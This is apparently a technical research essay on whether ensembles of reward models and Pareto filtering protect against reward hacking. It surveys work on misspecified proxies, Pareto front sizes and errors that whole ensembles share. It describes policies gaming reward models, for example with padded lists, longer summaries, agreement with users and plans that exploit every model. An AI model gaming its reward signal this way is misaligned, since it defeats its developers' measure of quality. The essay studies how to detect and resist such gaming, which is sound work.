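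*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement for a single unhackable proxy "clearly too restrictive". Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition of an unhackable proxy is arguably too strict, because it treats a good policy with a low score as seriously as a bad policy with a high one, even though a search for high scores is unlikely to find the good policy. Their example is an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. This reasoning is weaker for a Pareto filter applied to a fixed list, since a good plan with low scores may already be on the list, and the filter will discard it if another plan dominates it.

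Fixed lists of options also allow more error in a proxy. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is not a multiple of the true reward, yet it never reverses the true order of any of the eight combinations. A proxy that rewards only the attic does, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. If the robot may act at random, the first proxy fails too, because it ranks cleaning the attic half the time (scored 0.5, truly worth 0.5) above always cleaning the kitchen (scored 0, truly worth 1).

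Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies and any reward function, some other reward function ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair. It only turns strict preferences into ties or ties into strict preferences. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding the condition that the policies' lists of visit counts do not all lie on one line. It also shows that a finite set of policies gives no such guarantee when the error is in the agent's model of how the world responds to its actions. Candidate reward models that cover the true objective are therefore of limited use if they score inaccurate forecasts.

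The five-plan example also benefits from having a short list. The three models don't cover the true objective. A weighted sum that matched the true differences between Sound, Modest and Default would have to give model 3 a weight of zero and the other two models weights that add up to 1, with no constant. Tuned-1 would then be worth at least 2, but its true value is 1. Even so, whenever one of the five plans dominates another, the dominating plan is truly better.

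Random mixtures remove that protection. Choosing Sound half the time and each tuned plan a quarter of the time scores 9, 6.5 and 5 under the three models. This mixture dominates Modest, which scores 6, 6 and 5, but it is worth only 4, compared with 6 for Modest. The mixture is on the front because no other mixture dominates it. A developer who replaced Modest with it would lose a third of the value, although Sound would have been a good replacement.

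### Features that no candidate mentions

A weighted sum of the candidates leaves out anything that all of them leave out. If people care about $x + y + z$ and no candidate includes $z$, the candidates cannot cover the true objective unless $z$ is fixed or tied to the features they include. When resources are limited, maximising the scores tends to sacrifice $z$ completely.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people value. Each has a lower bound, and a resource constraint prevents them from all growing without limit. A robot gradually improves a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of them. If the process settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lower bound. If one were above its bound, the robot could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, then use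 the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

The same argument applies to a whole ensemble. Suppose each candidate's score rises with the features it depends on and is unaffected by the rest. Consider a new plan that lowers a feature no candidate depends on and uses the freed resources to raise one that at least one candidate does. The new plan scores higher under every candidate that depends on the raised feature and the same under the others, so it dominates the old one. If all such plans are available, every plan on the Pareto front sets every feature that no candidate depends on to its minimum. Removing dominated plans is enough to produce this result, even if nobody maximises a score.

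Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, since well-being is extremely hard to measure. As the system optimizes this proxy, the total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same eventually happens with any other pair of attributes.

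Driving an attribute to its minimum isn't always harmful, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the final state "may not even be suboptimal". To show when it is harmful, they add a condition called compactness. Roughly, it requires that, for any chosen level of value, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. They prove that compactness holds exactly when optimising every incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any chosen level, provided that some attribute the proxy omits can fall low enough.

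Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. In his example, two features $x$ and $y$ each have a minimum of zero, the true value is $x + y$, and the resource constraint is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The best feasible state is about (3.32, 3.32), worth 6.64. Maximising the proxy $x$ leads to about (4.25, 0), worth 4.25, which is a loss from a starting state of (3, 3), worth 6, but a gain from (2, 2), worth 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why only the first is a loss. The theorem establishes only that optimisation would do harm if $y$ could fall far enough, and here $y$ can't fall below zero.

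Compactness is too strong because it excludes any true utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. Neth replaces $x + y$ with an S-shaped function of the same sum, which ranks the states in the same order but takes only values between 0 and 1. Maximising $x$ still leads to the same poor corner, but compactness no longer holds.

He proposes two conditions in its place:

- *Minimal Balance* holds if every truly best feasible state has at least one unmentioned feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then can't lead to a truly best state.
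- *Actual Balance* holds if some unmentioned feature is above its minimum at the start, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is truly worse than the start. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing.

The example satisfies Minimal Balance from either starting point. It satisfies Actual Balance from (3, 3), because no state with $y = 0$ has a value above 4.25. It does not satisfy Actual Balance from (2, 2).

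These conditions fit the problem better because they depend on what people would lose and don't require that the loss could be unlimited, but whether they hold is a question of fact. Neth supports Actual Balance with the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. Publishing more papers of slightly less significance might be an improvement, but no number of papers would make up for having no significance at all. The condition is plausible for features that matter a great deal, but less so for minor ones. The results also describe only where optimisation ends up, so stopping early may avoid the harm.

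Neth accepts that it can help to use a set of proxies and make sure to do well on all of them, but points out that the set can still miss features that matter if nobody can measure them. The dominance argument above supports him. Adding a candidate that includes a neglected feature gives plans that preserve the feature a chance to stay on the front, but adding even ten more candidates that ignore it does not.

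Another remedy is to restrict the available plans. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot keeps every attribute the proxy omits at its starting level, a proxy that values the other attributes correctly doesn't fail in this way. Coverage is needed only where the available plans differ, so a feature that never changes can't cause a mistake. But Neth objects that it is hard to hold something constant without being able to measure it.

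### Answers to the three questions

If the candidates cover the true objective and the list of plans is finite, at least one plan that is best under the true objective is on the front. Any plan that dominates a best plan is at least as good under the true objective, so it is also a best plan. The same reasoning applies to any plan that dominates that one, and because the list is finite, the process must end at a plan on the front.

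Removing dominated plans may discard some that are as good as those kept. For example, if the true objective is $2x + y$, the plans (1, 0) and (0, 2) are both worth 2. The second dominates the first because it scores 4 under the other candidate, $x + 2y$, while the first scores 1. This can happen only when some candidate has a weight of zero in the true objective. If every weight is positive, a plan that dominates another is strictly better under the true objective, so every best plan stays.

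If the candidates cover the true objective, a worse plan can't remove a better one, and every discarded plan has a replacement on the front that is truly at least as good. The developer can't confirm coverage from the scores, but can look for evidence against it by asking careful judges to compare plans where one dominates the other. One reliable verdict in favour of the dominated plan shows that the candidates don't cover the true objective. Agreement on a thousand pairs is encouraging, but the judges could still favour the dominated plan in an untested pair.

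Coverage does not guarantee that the other plans on the front are acceptable. In Neth's example, suppose the developer uses both $x$ and $y$ as candidates. They cover the true objective, $x + y$, perfectly. The front is the whole curve from (0, 4.25) to (4.25, 0), which includes the best state in the middle. The filter discards (3, 3), which is worth 6, because the best state dominates it. But it keeps both ends of the curve, which are worth only 4.25 each, because each has the highest possible score on one feature.

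## Why plans that exploit a single model stay on the front

The filter keeps both ends of Neth's curve, as well as Tuned-1 and Tuned-2, because each scores highest under one candidate. If plan $p$ scores higher under candidate $i$ than every other available plan, no other plan can dominate it, since a dominating plan would have to score at least as high as $p$ under every candidate.

1. A plan $q$ that dominates $p$ must match or beat it under every candidate, so $J_i(q) \ge J_i(p)$.
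2. No other plan scores that high under candidate $i$, so no plan dominates $p$.

This argument doesn't depend on $p$'s other scores. If Tuned-1 scored −1,000 under models 2 and 3, it would still be on the front, because Sound would still be 13 points behind it under model 1. The filter therefore lets a search exploit any one model as fully as if the developer had no others. Adding a fourth model, however accurate, wouldn't help. A new plan could dominate Tuned-1 only if it scored at least 20 under model 1.

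A flaw in a reward model usually affects more than one plan. Suppose model 1 overrates flattery and gives a hundred flattering responses higher scores than any honest response. No honest response can then dominate a flattering one, so only another flattering response can keep a flattering response off the front. If their scores under the three models are unrelated, about 14 of the hundred will be on the front.

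### How the front grows with the number of models

That figure comes from a formula for the average size of the front. Suppose there are $n$ plans and $k$ models, each model's scores are independent of the others', and there are no ties. Rank the plans by their scores under one of the models, best first. Only the $i-1$ plans above the $i$-th plan can dominate it, so it is on the front exactly when none of them beats it under all of the remaining $k-1$ models. In other words, it must be on the front of the first $i$ plans when only those $k-1$ models count. That smaller front has $E(i,k-1)$ members on average, and the $i$-th plan is as likely as any of the others to be one of them, so its chance is $E(i,k-1)/i$. Adding up the chances gives

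$$E(n,k) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{E(i,k-1)}{i}, \qquad E(n,1) = 1.$$

*Algorithms and analyses for maximal vector computation* (Godfrey, Shipley and Gryz, 2006) uses this formula to study database searches for undominated records. In its test with five million random records, the front had 2,840 members under five criteria and 128,058 under nine, close to the predicted sizes.

Bhattacharjee, Ilienko and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Gaussian to stable and back* that dominance depends only on the order of the scores, so results for uniformly distributed scores hold for any independent, continuous scores. Whether the scores are independent matters much more than how they are distributed. Godfrey and colleagues note that only one record is undominated if all the criteria rank the records identically, and that fronts become large when criteria conflict.

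Shang and Kitsuregawa (2013), in *Skyline Operator on Anti-correlated Distributions*, model the conflicting case. They keep only points whose scores add up to nearly the same total, so that a point that does better on one criterion tends to do worse on the others. Hotels are a familiar example, since the good ones near the beach are expensive. Their formula gives a minimum for the average front, and the front grows towards the whole list as the conflict becomes more severe. For 1,000 plans, the two formulas give these averages:

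| Number of models | Front, independent scores | Front, conflicting scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | at least 55 |
| 3 | 29 | at least 242 |
| 4 | 76 | at least 496 |
| 5 | 157 | at least 717 |

With ten independent models, the front contains about 765 of the 1,000 plans on average. With twenty, the filter discards almost none. One plan beats another under all $k$ independent models with probability $2^{-k}$, and 1,000 plans form 999,000 ordered pairs, so the expected number of discarded plans is at most $999{,}000/2^{20}$, or about 0.95. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, prove that the change from discarding some plans to discarding none is sharp for long lists. When the number of models exceeds $2.885 \ln n$ by a margin that grows with the number of plans $n$, the chance that the filter discards anything shrinks to zero. For 1,000 plans, $2.885 \ln n$ is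 just under 20.

The filter removes a larger share of plans from a longer list. *Maxima in hypercubes*, a 2005 paper on the same counting problem, gives the front's growth for a fixed number of models as roughly $(\ln n)^{k-1}/(k-1)!$, which is much slower than the growth of the list. With five independent models, the front contains about 16% of 1,000 plans but 0.2% of a million.

How often the reward models disagree probably varies a good deal between real ensembles. Models trained on the same human comparisons should rank most ordinary responses the same way, which keeps the front short, but they are also more likely to share errors. Models that measure competing concerns, such as correctness and brevity, will disagree more often.

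However, a short front is no safer. With two independent models, about seven of the 1,000 plans are on the front, and those seven almost always include a different top scorer for each model. If one model is badly wrong, the plan that scores highest under it makes up a larger share of a short front than of a long one.

### When every plan is on the front

Pareto dominance has also been studied for idealised learning agents that are uncertain about their environment. A policy's expected rewards in the possible environments take the place of a plan's scores under the candidate reward models. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter proved that no policy dominates a Bayes-optimal one, which maximises the average of the expected rewards weighted by the probability of each environment. Because every weight is above zero, a dominating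 policy would have an average higher than the maximum, which is impossible.

Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal. It turned out to be a very weak one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that if the possible environments include every computable one, every policy is Pareto optimal, including policies that do nothing or act foolishly. Their proof gives each policy a "buddy environment" that protects it from a rival:

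1. Take any policy $\pi$, and suppose that a rival $\sigma$ dominates it. Since the two earn different amounts somewhere, there is a history that both could produce, after which they choose different actions while later rewards still count.
2. Construct an environment that reproduces this history. If the agent then takes the action $\pi$ would take, it receives the maximum reward, 1, at every later step. If it does anything else, it receives 0 at every later step.
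3. The two policies earn the same amount up to that point, and $\pi$ earns more afterwards. So $\sigma$ doesn't dominate $\pi$ after all.

The buddy environment depends only on one finite history and one action, so it is computable even if $\pi$ is not, and it needs only finitely many states. Much smaller classes of environments are therefore enough to make Pareto optimality trivial, as Leike and Hutter remark.

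The same construction works for reward functions. A buddy reward for a plan gives it 1 and every other plan 0. If the ensemble contains one for each plan, every plan is the sole top scorer under some candidate, so the filter discards nothing. Far fewer candidates can have this effect. In the five-plan example, a fourth candidate that gives Default 2, Modest 1 and the rest 0 would put both discarded plans back on the front. Two candidates are enough for a list of any length if they rank the plans in opposite orders without ties.

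No developer would deliberately write a buddy reward, which favors one plan and scores all the others equally, but one who tried to allow for every possible objective would include a buddy reward for every plan. These rewards would satisfy the weighted-sum condition, because for a finite list of plans, some non-negative combination of them plus a constant matches any true objective. But the filter would then discard no plans, so its guarantee about discarded plans would be empty. To remove any plans, the developer has to rule out some objectives beforehand, and any of those might be the true one.

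*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) replaces Pareto optimality with a requirement that an agent uncertain about its environment eventually do as well as the best policy. Leike proves that an agent can meet a version of this requirement by repeatedly picking an environment at random, according to its current beliefs, and acting as if it were the real one. This method doesn't carry over to agents trained on several reward models. Leike's agent learns from the rewards it receives, but an agent trained on reward models receives only their scores, and more scores can't reveal which model is right.

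### Rounded and hollow fronts

One natural way to choose a plan from the front is to weight each candidate reward by the probability that it is the true objective, then maximise the expected reward. Whether this leads to a compromise depends on the shape of the front. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) imagines a robot that can stay in a left-hand or a right-hand square. One candidate gives it a point for each turn on the left, and the other gives it a point for each turn on the right. If the robot considers the first candidate 50.1% likely and the second 49.9% likely, it maximises expected reward by going left and staying there. The front is a straight line, because dividing time between the squares earns at best a weighted average of the rewards for staying in one or the other, so even this small difference in belief is enough to rule out a compromise.

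Armstrong then adds two more squares. One gives 0.7 points a turn under the first candidate and 0.5 under the second, and the other gives the reverse. The front now bulges outwards. At the same beliefs, the first new square is worth about 0.6 points a turn, compared with 0.501 for the left-hand square, so the robot chooses the new square as a compromise. It would go to the left-hand square only if it considered the first candidate more than 62.5% likely.

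In a third version, the extra squares give 1.5 points under one candidate reward model and −0.1 under the other. If each square's rewards under the two models are plotted against each other, the left-hand and right-hand squares now fall below the line joining the two extremes. The robot goes to an extreme square, which is worth about 0.7 points a turn in expectation but scores below doing nothing under one of the models.

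Armstrong first explained the difference by whether the candidates' combined score rises or falls. A commenter pointed out that the harmful squares have the higher total, 1.4 against 1.2, and Armstrong revised the post. The commenter's explanation was that only strong beliefs lead to an extreme choice on a bulging front, while moderate beliefs are enough on a flat or hollow one. Changing a candidate's scale only moves the point at which one extreme replaces the other.

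With only models 1 and 2, the five-plan example has a hollow front, so no weighting of the two picks Sound. Tuned-1 wins if model 1 has more than about 31% of the weight, and Tuned-2 wins if it has less. Halving all of model 1's scores raises that threshold to about 47%. Adding model 3 helps Sound only if the developer gives that model a lot of weight. If models 1 and 2 split the rest equally, model 3 must have more than half for Sound to win.

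Fronts tend to bulge outward when each objective has diminishing returns. Suppose ten hours of work can be split between two goals, and each goal is worth the square root of the hours spent on it. Spending all ten hours on one goal gives about (3.2, 0), while an even split gives (2.2, 2.2), much better than the (1.6, 1.6) halfway between the extremes. Armstrong suggests that people fear extreme outcomes partly because they know their values work like this. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun isn't as good as one with both. A reward model's mistake can have the opposite effect if it gives one strange plan a very high score. The front then stretches far out in one direction, and sensible compromises fall below the straight line between the extremes.

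Armstrong argues that an extreme choice can be reasonable. In the two-square case, before anyone knows which candidate is more probable, picking one square and staying there does better in expectation under either candidate than walking back and forth, which wastes turns moving between squares. But this defence requires that the true objective be among the candidates and not have an unfairly low probability, that the scores be on comparable scales, and that any diminishing returns be built in. Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, added that it assumes the robot can't learn more about the true objective. The defence doesn't apply to choosing Tuned-1, because its 20 points come from an error in model 1.

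### Limiting the trade-offs

Some plans on the front make trades that hardly anyone would accept. Suppose a sixth plan, Lopsided, scores 7.1, −100 and 7. Compared with Sound, it gains 0.1 points under model 1, loses 107 under model 2 and ties under model 3. The 0.1-point gain is enough to prevent Sound from dominating it. Researchers who study evolutionary search call plans like this dominance-resistant solutions. They are terrible by at least one measure, but almost nothing dominates them because they are slightly better by another.

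The standard repair is proper efficiency, which Arthur Geoffrion, a specialist in operations research, proposed in 1968. It sets a limit $M$ on how good a trade a plan may pass up. A plan $p$ on the front is properly efficient if, whenever a rival $q$ scores higher under some model $i$, there is a model $j$ under which $q$ scores lower and

$$\frac{J_i(q) - J_i(p)}{J_j(p) - J_j(q)} \le M.$$

Geoffrion's definition requires only that some finite $M$ exist. This excludes some plans when there are infinitely many, but on a finite list every plan on the front passes. To remove any of them, the developer has to pick a value for $M$.

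The strongest alternative to Lopsided is Sound, which gains 107 points under model 2 and loses 0.1 under model 1, a ratio of 1,070. Any limit below that ratio removes Lopsided. Switching from Tuned-1 to Sound gains 5 points under model 2 but loses 13 under model 1, a ratio of only 0.38. The ratio is low because the error that raises Tuned-1's score also increases the apparent loss from switching to any other plan. Even the best alternative to Tuned-1 by this test, Tuned-2, has a ratio of only 0.44.

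A stricter limit makes matters worse. The middle column below gives the smallest $M$ at which each plan stays:

| Plan | Smallest $M$, original scores | Smallest $M$, model 1's scores divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 1,070 | 10,700 |
| Sound | 2.6 | 0.75 |
| Tuned-2 | 2.25 | 1.33 |
| Tuned-1 | 0.44 | 4.44 |

As the developer lowers $M$, Lopsided drops out first, Sound second, and Tuned-1 last. Sound is the best plan, but it looks like a poor choice because switching to Tuned-1 appears to gain 13 points under model 1 for a loss of 5 under model 2.

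The last column shows how much this test, unlike dominance, depends on scale. If the developer divides model 1's scores by ten, a limit of 1 keeps Sound and removes the other three plans. But to choose that scale, the developer has to know how much a point from model 1 is worth compared with a point from model 2, which can't be learned from separately trained reward models. Rescaling the models so that their typical scores match would help only if model 1's scores on ordinary plans also indicated how much too high its scores are on unusual ones.

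Setting a limit on trade-offs is closely related to choosing weights. Hutter shows that if a policy maximises a weighted average of rewards and switching to another lowers the reward in only one environment, the gain in any other environment is at most that loss multiplied by the ratio of the two weights. The weights therefore imply a limit on trade-offs, but they don't provide an independent standard. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, some choice of weights brings its average as close as desired to the maximum.

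## When a plan scores highly with every model for the wrong reason

Tuned-1 and Tuned-2 each exploit an error in one model, and Sound stays on the Pareto front with them. A plan that exploits all three models is worse because it removes good plans from the front. Suppose the developer's search finds such a plan, Exploit, which scores 9 under every model but has a true value of 0.

| Plan | Scores under models 1, 2, 3 | Average score | Highest minus lowest | True value |
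|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuned-1 | 20, 2, 3 | 8.3 | 18 | 1 |
| Sound | 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Modest | 6, 6, 5 | 5.7 | 1 | 6 |
| Default | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Tuned-2 | 2, 10, 3 | 5 | 8 | 1 |

Exploit scores higher than Sound, Modest and Default under every model, so it dominates all three. It doesn't dominate Tuned-1, which scores 20 under model 1, or Tuned-2, which scores 10 under model 2. The front is now Exploit, Tuned-1 and Tuned-2, and the filter has discarded every plan worth more than 1. A plan picked at random from this front is worth 0.67 on average, compared with 3.33 for one picked from the whole list.

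Any rule that never picks a dominated plan will reject Sound when Exploit is available. Maximising the average score, or any other weighted sum with positive weights, is such a rule. The worst-case rule also picks Exploit, because its lowest score is 9 and Sound's is 7. Requiring a margin of 1.5 to allow for noise doesn't change the result, because Exploit scores 2 points higher than Sound under each model. To choose Sound, the developer needs either information from outside the three models or a rule that sometimes picks a dominated plan.

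Adding more reward models helps only if at least one of them scores the Exploit plan below the Sound plan. The models can all share an error because they all omit the same feature, or because they all learned the same mistake from human comparisons.

### Flaws that whole ensembles have shared

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google, 2023) reports several real counterparts of Exploit. The researchers studied three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that are factually consistent with a source document. They pretrained five copies of a language model from different random seeds, so each copy had different starting parameters and learned from a different sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, producing 25 reward models per task at each of three sizes. This let them compare ensembles of five separately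 pretrained reward models with ensembles of five that shared one pretrained copy and differed only in fine-tuning.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on data like their training data. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on the Reddit task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of these models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked the same one only 57% of the time if they came from the same pretrained copy and 40% if they didn't.

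Averaging makes use of those differences. In one test, each ensemble picked the summary with the highest average score out of 64. A larger reward model scored the chosen summary above an ordinary one from the same language model 90% of the time when the ensemble's members had different pretraining, 87.3% when they had the same pretraining, and 85.3% when a single reward model made the choice. But the larger reward model was trained on the same human comparisons, so it may have shared some of the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those comparisons, and this revealed more reward hacking in the policies they trained by reinforcement learning.

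Some flaws persisted even with the more varied ensembles. About half of the assistant's replies became lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the human data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers. A summary with few details contains few mistakes, so any model that checks only for mistakes will score it highly. On that task, ensembles improved little on single models.

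Eisenstein and colleagues explain that this can happen when training pushes a policy far from the boundary between responses that people prefer and responses that they reject, into regions where all the ensemble's members extrapolate in the same wrong way. Near the boundary, the members' scores differ, and that disagreement is a useful signal of uncertainty.

Reward models trained since then still share some errors. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the leader of a standard benchmark. All five favoured confident wrong answers over the same answers with a note of doubt, and adding doubt to correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five also tended to side with users. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a model otherwise ranked correctly, it favoured the suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time,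 depending on the model.

The five models did not share a bias on length. The oldest favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them, probably because their developers had overcorrected. A Pareto filter handles opposite errors like these well, because a padded wrong answer gains under one model and loses under another. An answer that agrees with a mistaken user may gain under all of them, but a shared tendency doesn't make every model fail on the same question. The filter discards the correct answer only where no model ranks it above the agreeable one, so it makes this mistake no more often than the model least prone to it.

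A shared error can also lower a good plan's score with every model. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two language models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". A grader, in most runs another language model, gave 1 point for an answer it accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". If every grader in an ensemble scored this way and rejected a correct answer, "I don't know" would dominate that answer.

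Yue and Vance set some graders to accept only 35% of the untrained model's answers, so that the model would learn to express uncertainty. At that level, the graders rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. One model's 750 training questions included 12 of this kind that it answered correctly, and a grader rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it could name before, although none of the questions about them had appeared in training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it still gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

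A majority vote of five graders didn't help. It rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the two language models trained on it refused 85% and 95% of the questions about capitals that they could answer. Overall accuracy and the overall rate of "I don't know" didn't reveal the problem. Models trained with random rejections refused about as many answerable questions in total, but their refusals were spread over all kinds of question.

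### Why averaging leaves the shared part

Afrin and Shihab separate the errors that an ensemble removes from those that it keeps. In the notation used so far, they write each model's score for a response $p$ as

$$J_i(p) = J^*(p) + b_i + e_i(p).$$

The offset $b_i$ is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it can't affect which response has the highest score. The error $e_i(p)$ varies from one response to another and averages zero. In the simplest case it has two independent parts, $e_i(p) = c(p) + u_i(p)$, where $c$ is common to all the models and $u_i$ belongs to model $i$ alone. With $k$ models, the error of the average score, $\bar e$, has variance

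$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{k}.$$

Adding models shrinks the second term and leaves the first untouched. If each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between two models' errors is $r$, the same quantity is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,r\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{k_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

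The effective number of models, $k_{\text{eff}}$, is the number of models with uncorrelated errors that would give an equally reliable average. If the errors have a correlation of $r = 0.5$, five models give a $k_{\text{eff}}$ of $5/3$, or about 1.67, and a hundred give 1.98. Adding more models cannot raise it above $1/r = 2$.

Picking the response with the highest average score out of $K$ samples magnifies whatever error remains. In full, the $\sqrt{\log K}$ bound mentioned earlier is that, if very large errors are rare enough (heavy-tailed errors break this condition), the average score overstates the chosen response's quality by at most

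$$\bar b + \sqrt{2v\log K}$$

in expectation, where $\bar b$ is the average offset and $v$ equals $\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)$ for errors that follow a bell curve. The chosen response falls short of the best one in the sample by at most $2\sqrt{2v\log K}$ in expectation.

With $\sigma^2 = 1$, no offset and 32 responses, the limit on overstatement is 2.63 for one model, 2.04 for five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 1.18 for five models with unrelated errors. If the developer samples about 320 responses instead, the limit for the five correlated models rises to 2.63, the same as for one model with 32 responses.

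Another theoretical result also depends on how much error the models share. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) study a policy trained on the average of $n$ reward models, with a penalty for moving away from the original language model. They prove that its expected true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the true reward. Their bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the ensemble halves it. The proof assumes that the reward models are independent draws from a process that is right on average about every response, and they leave systematic bias to future work. A training process whose models tend to give Exploit a 9 violates this assumption, and averaging more of those models makes the wrong score less variable without correcting it.

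These results concern averages, whereas dominance depends on how often every model is wrong about the same pair of plans. Afrin and Shihab note, citing a proof by Chen, that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often this happens. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and no two of them have correlated mistakes. If the four equally likely outcomes are that all three are wrong or that exactly one is, they are all wrong together a quarter of the time. If the outcomes are instead that none is wrong or that exactly two are, they are never all wrong together. An ensemble with a reassuring effective number could therefore still be vulnerable to plans like Exploit.

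### What the scores can't reveal

It would be convenient if the developer could spot shared errors in the scores themselves. Afrin and Shihab prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. Take any function $h(p)$ that averages zero over the responses, add it to the true value and subtract it from every model's error:

$$J_i(p) = [\,J^*(p) + h(p)\,] + b_i + [\,e_i(p) - h(p)\,].$$

The two changes cancel, so every score stays the same although the true values are different. In the example, Exploit could be worth 0 and overrated by 9, or worth 9 and rated correctly, and the developer would see the same table either way. The Pareto front, the average, the lowest score and the amount of disagreement depend only on the scores, so they are also the same in both cases.

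Disagreement between the models exposes Tuned-1 and Tuned-2, whose highest and lowest scores differ by 18 and 8, but not Exploit, whose scores agree as perfectly as Sound's. A developer who threw out every plan whose scores differed by more than 5 would be left with Exploit, Sound, Modest and Default, and the Pareto filter would then choose Exploit alone.

A very small Pareto front can be a warning. If three models ranked 1,000 plans independently, the chance that the same plan came top under all three would be one in a million. A front with only one plan means that the models' rankings largely agree, at least at the top. That plan may be outstanding, or it may benefit from an error that all three models share. A shared error becomes more plausible the harder the developer has searched for high scores.

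Agreement between models from different companies is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the most common answer among 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent models. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. A majority vote of nine independent models with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

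All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than majority answers on the other items, which were right only 63.1% of the time. Using one model from each family didn't reduce the correlation between errors, and asking the models to reason step by step increased it.

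Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings. But even on items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones. The panel included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newer models that have since overtaken them may have different correlations.

A lot of disagreement among the reward models isn't reassuring either. As Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies on the Reddit task, their reward models agreed less and less about how to rank the outputs. Over the same period the summaries grew longer, which every model in the ensemble rewarded.

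### Checking against outside measures

Finding an error that the whole ensemble shares requires a measure of quality from outside it, such as an exact check of a mathematical answer, a careful human judgement or a reward model that played no part in choosing the response. Most such measures have errors of their own, which makes it harder to estimate how much error the ensemble shares.

Suppose an outside measure gives $J^*(p) + \eta(p)$, where $\eta$ is noise with variance $\tau^2$. The ensemble's average error measured against it is $\bar e - \eta$. If the noise is uncorrelated with the models' errors, this difference has variance $\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) + \tau^2$. The noise shifts every model's measured error by the same amount, so it looks exactly like an error that all of them share.

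Afrin and Shihab remove it by using two outside measures with noise $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$. If the two are unrelated to each other and to the models' errors, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar e - \eta_1,\; \bar e - \eta_2) = \mathrm{Var}(\bar e).$$

In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625 and a noise variance of 1, the estimate of the true variance was 1.626 with one measure and 0.623 with two.

The method fails if the outside measures share the ensemble's errors. If both overrate Exploit as much as the three models do, then $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ both contain the shared error $c$, and the subtraction removes it from the estimate. Afrin and Shihab consider the method most credible when the two measures work in different ways, such as an exact check and a separate reward model. When they compared two reward models from different families, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics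 and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, the developer would get very different answers depending on which model served as the standard.

A panel of stronger models is a common compromise. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy with one grader and evaluates it by the unanimous verdict of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on each criterion. The three match human graders about as well as human graders match each other, but the paper explicitly treats them as a stronger reference, not as the truth. The unanimous mistakes Kohli reports are a good reason for that caution.

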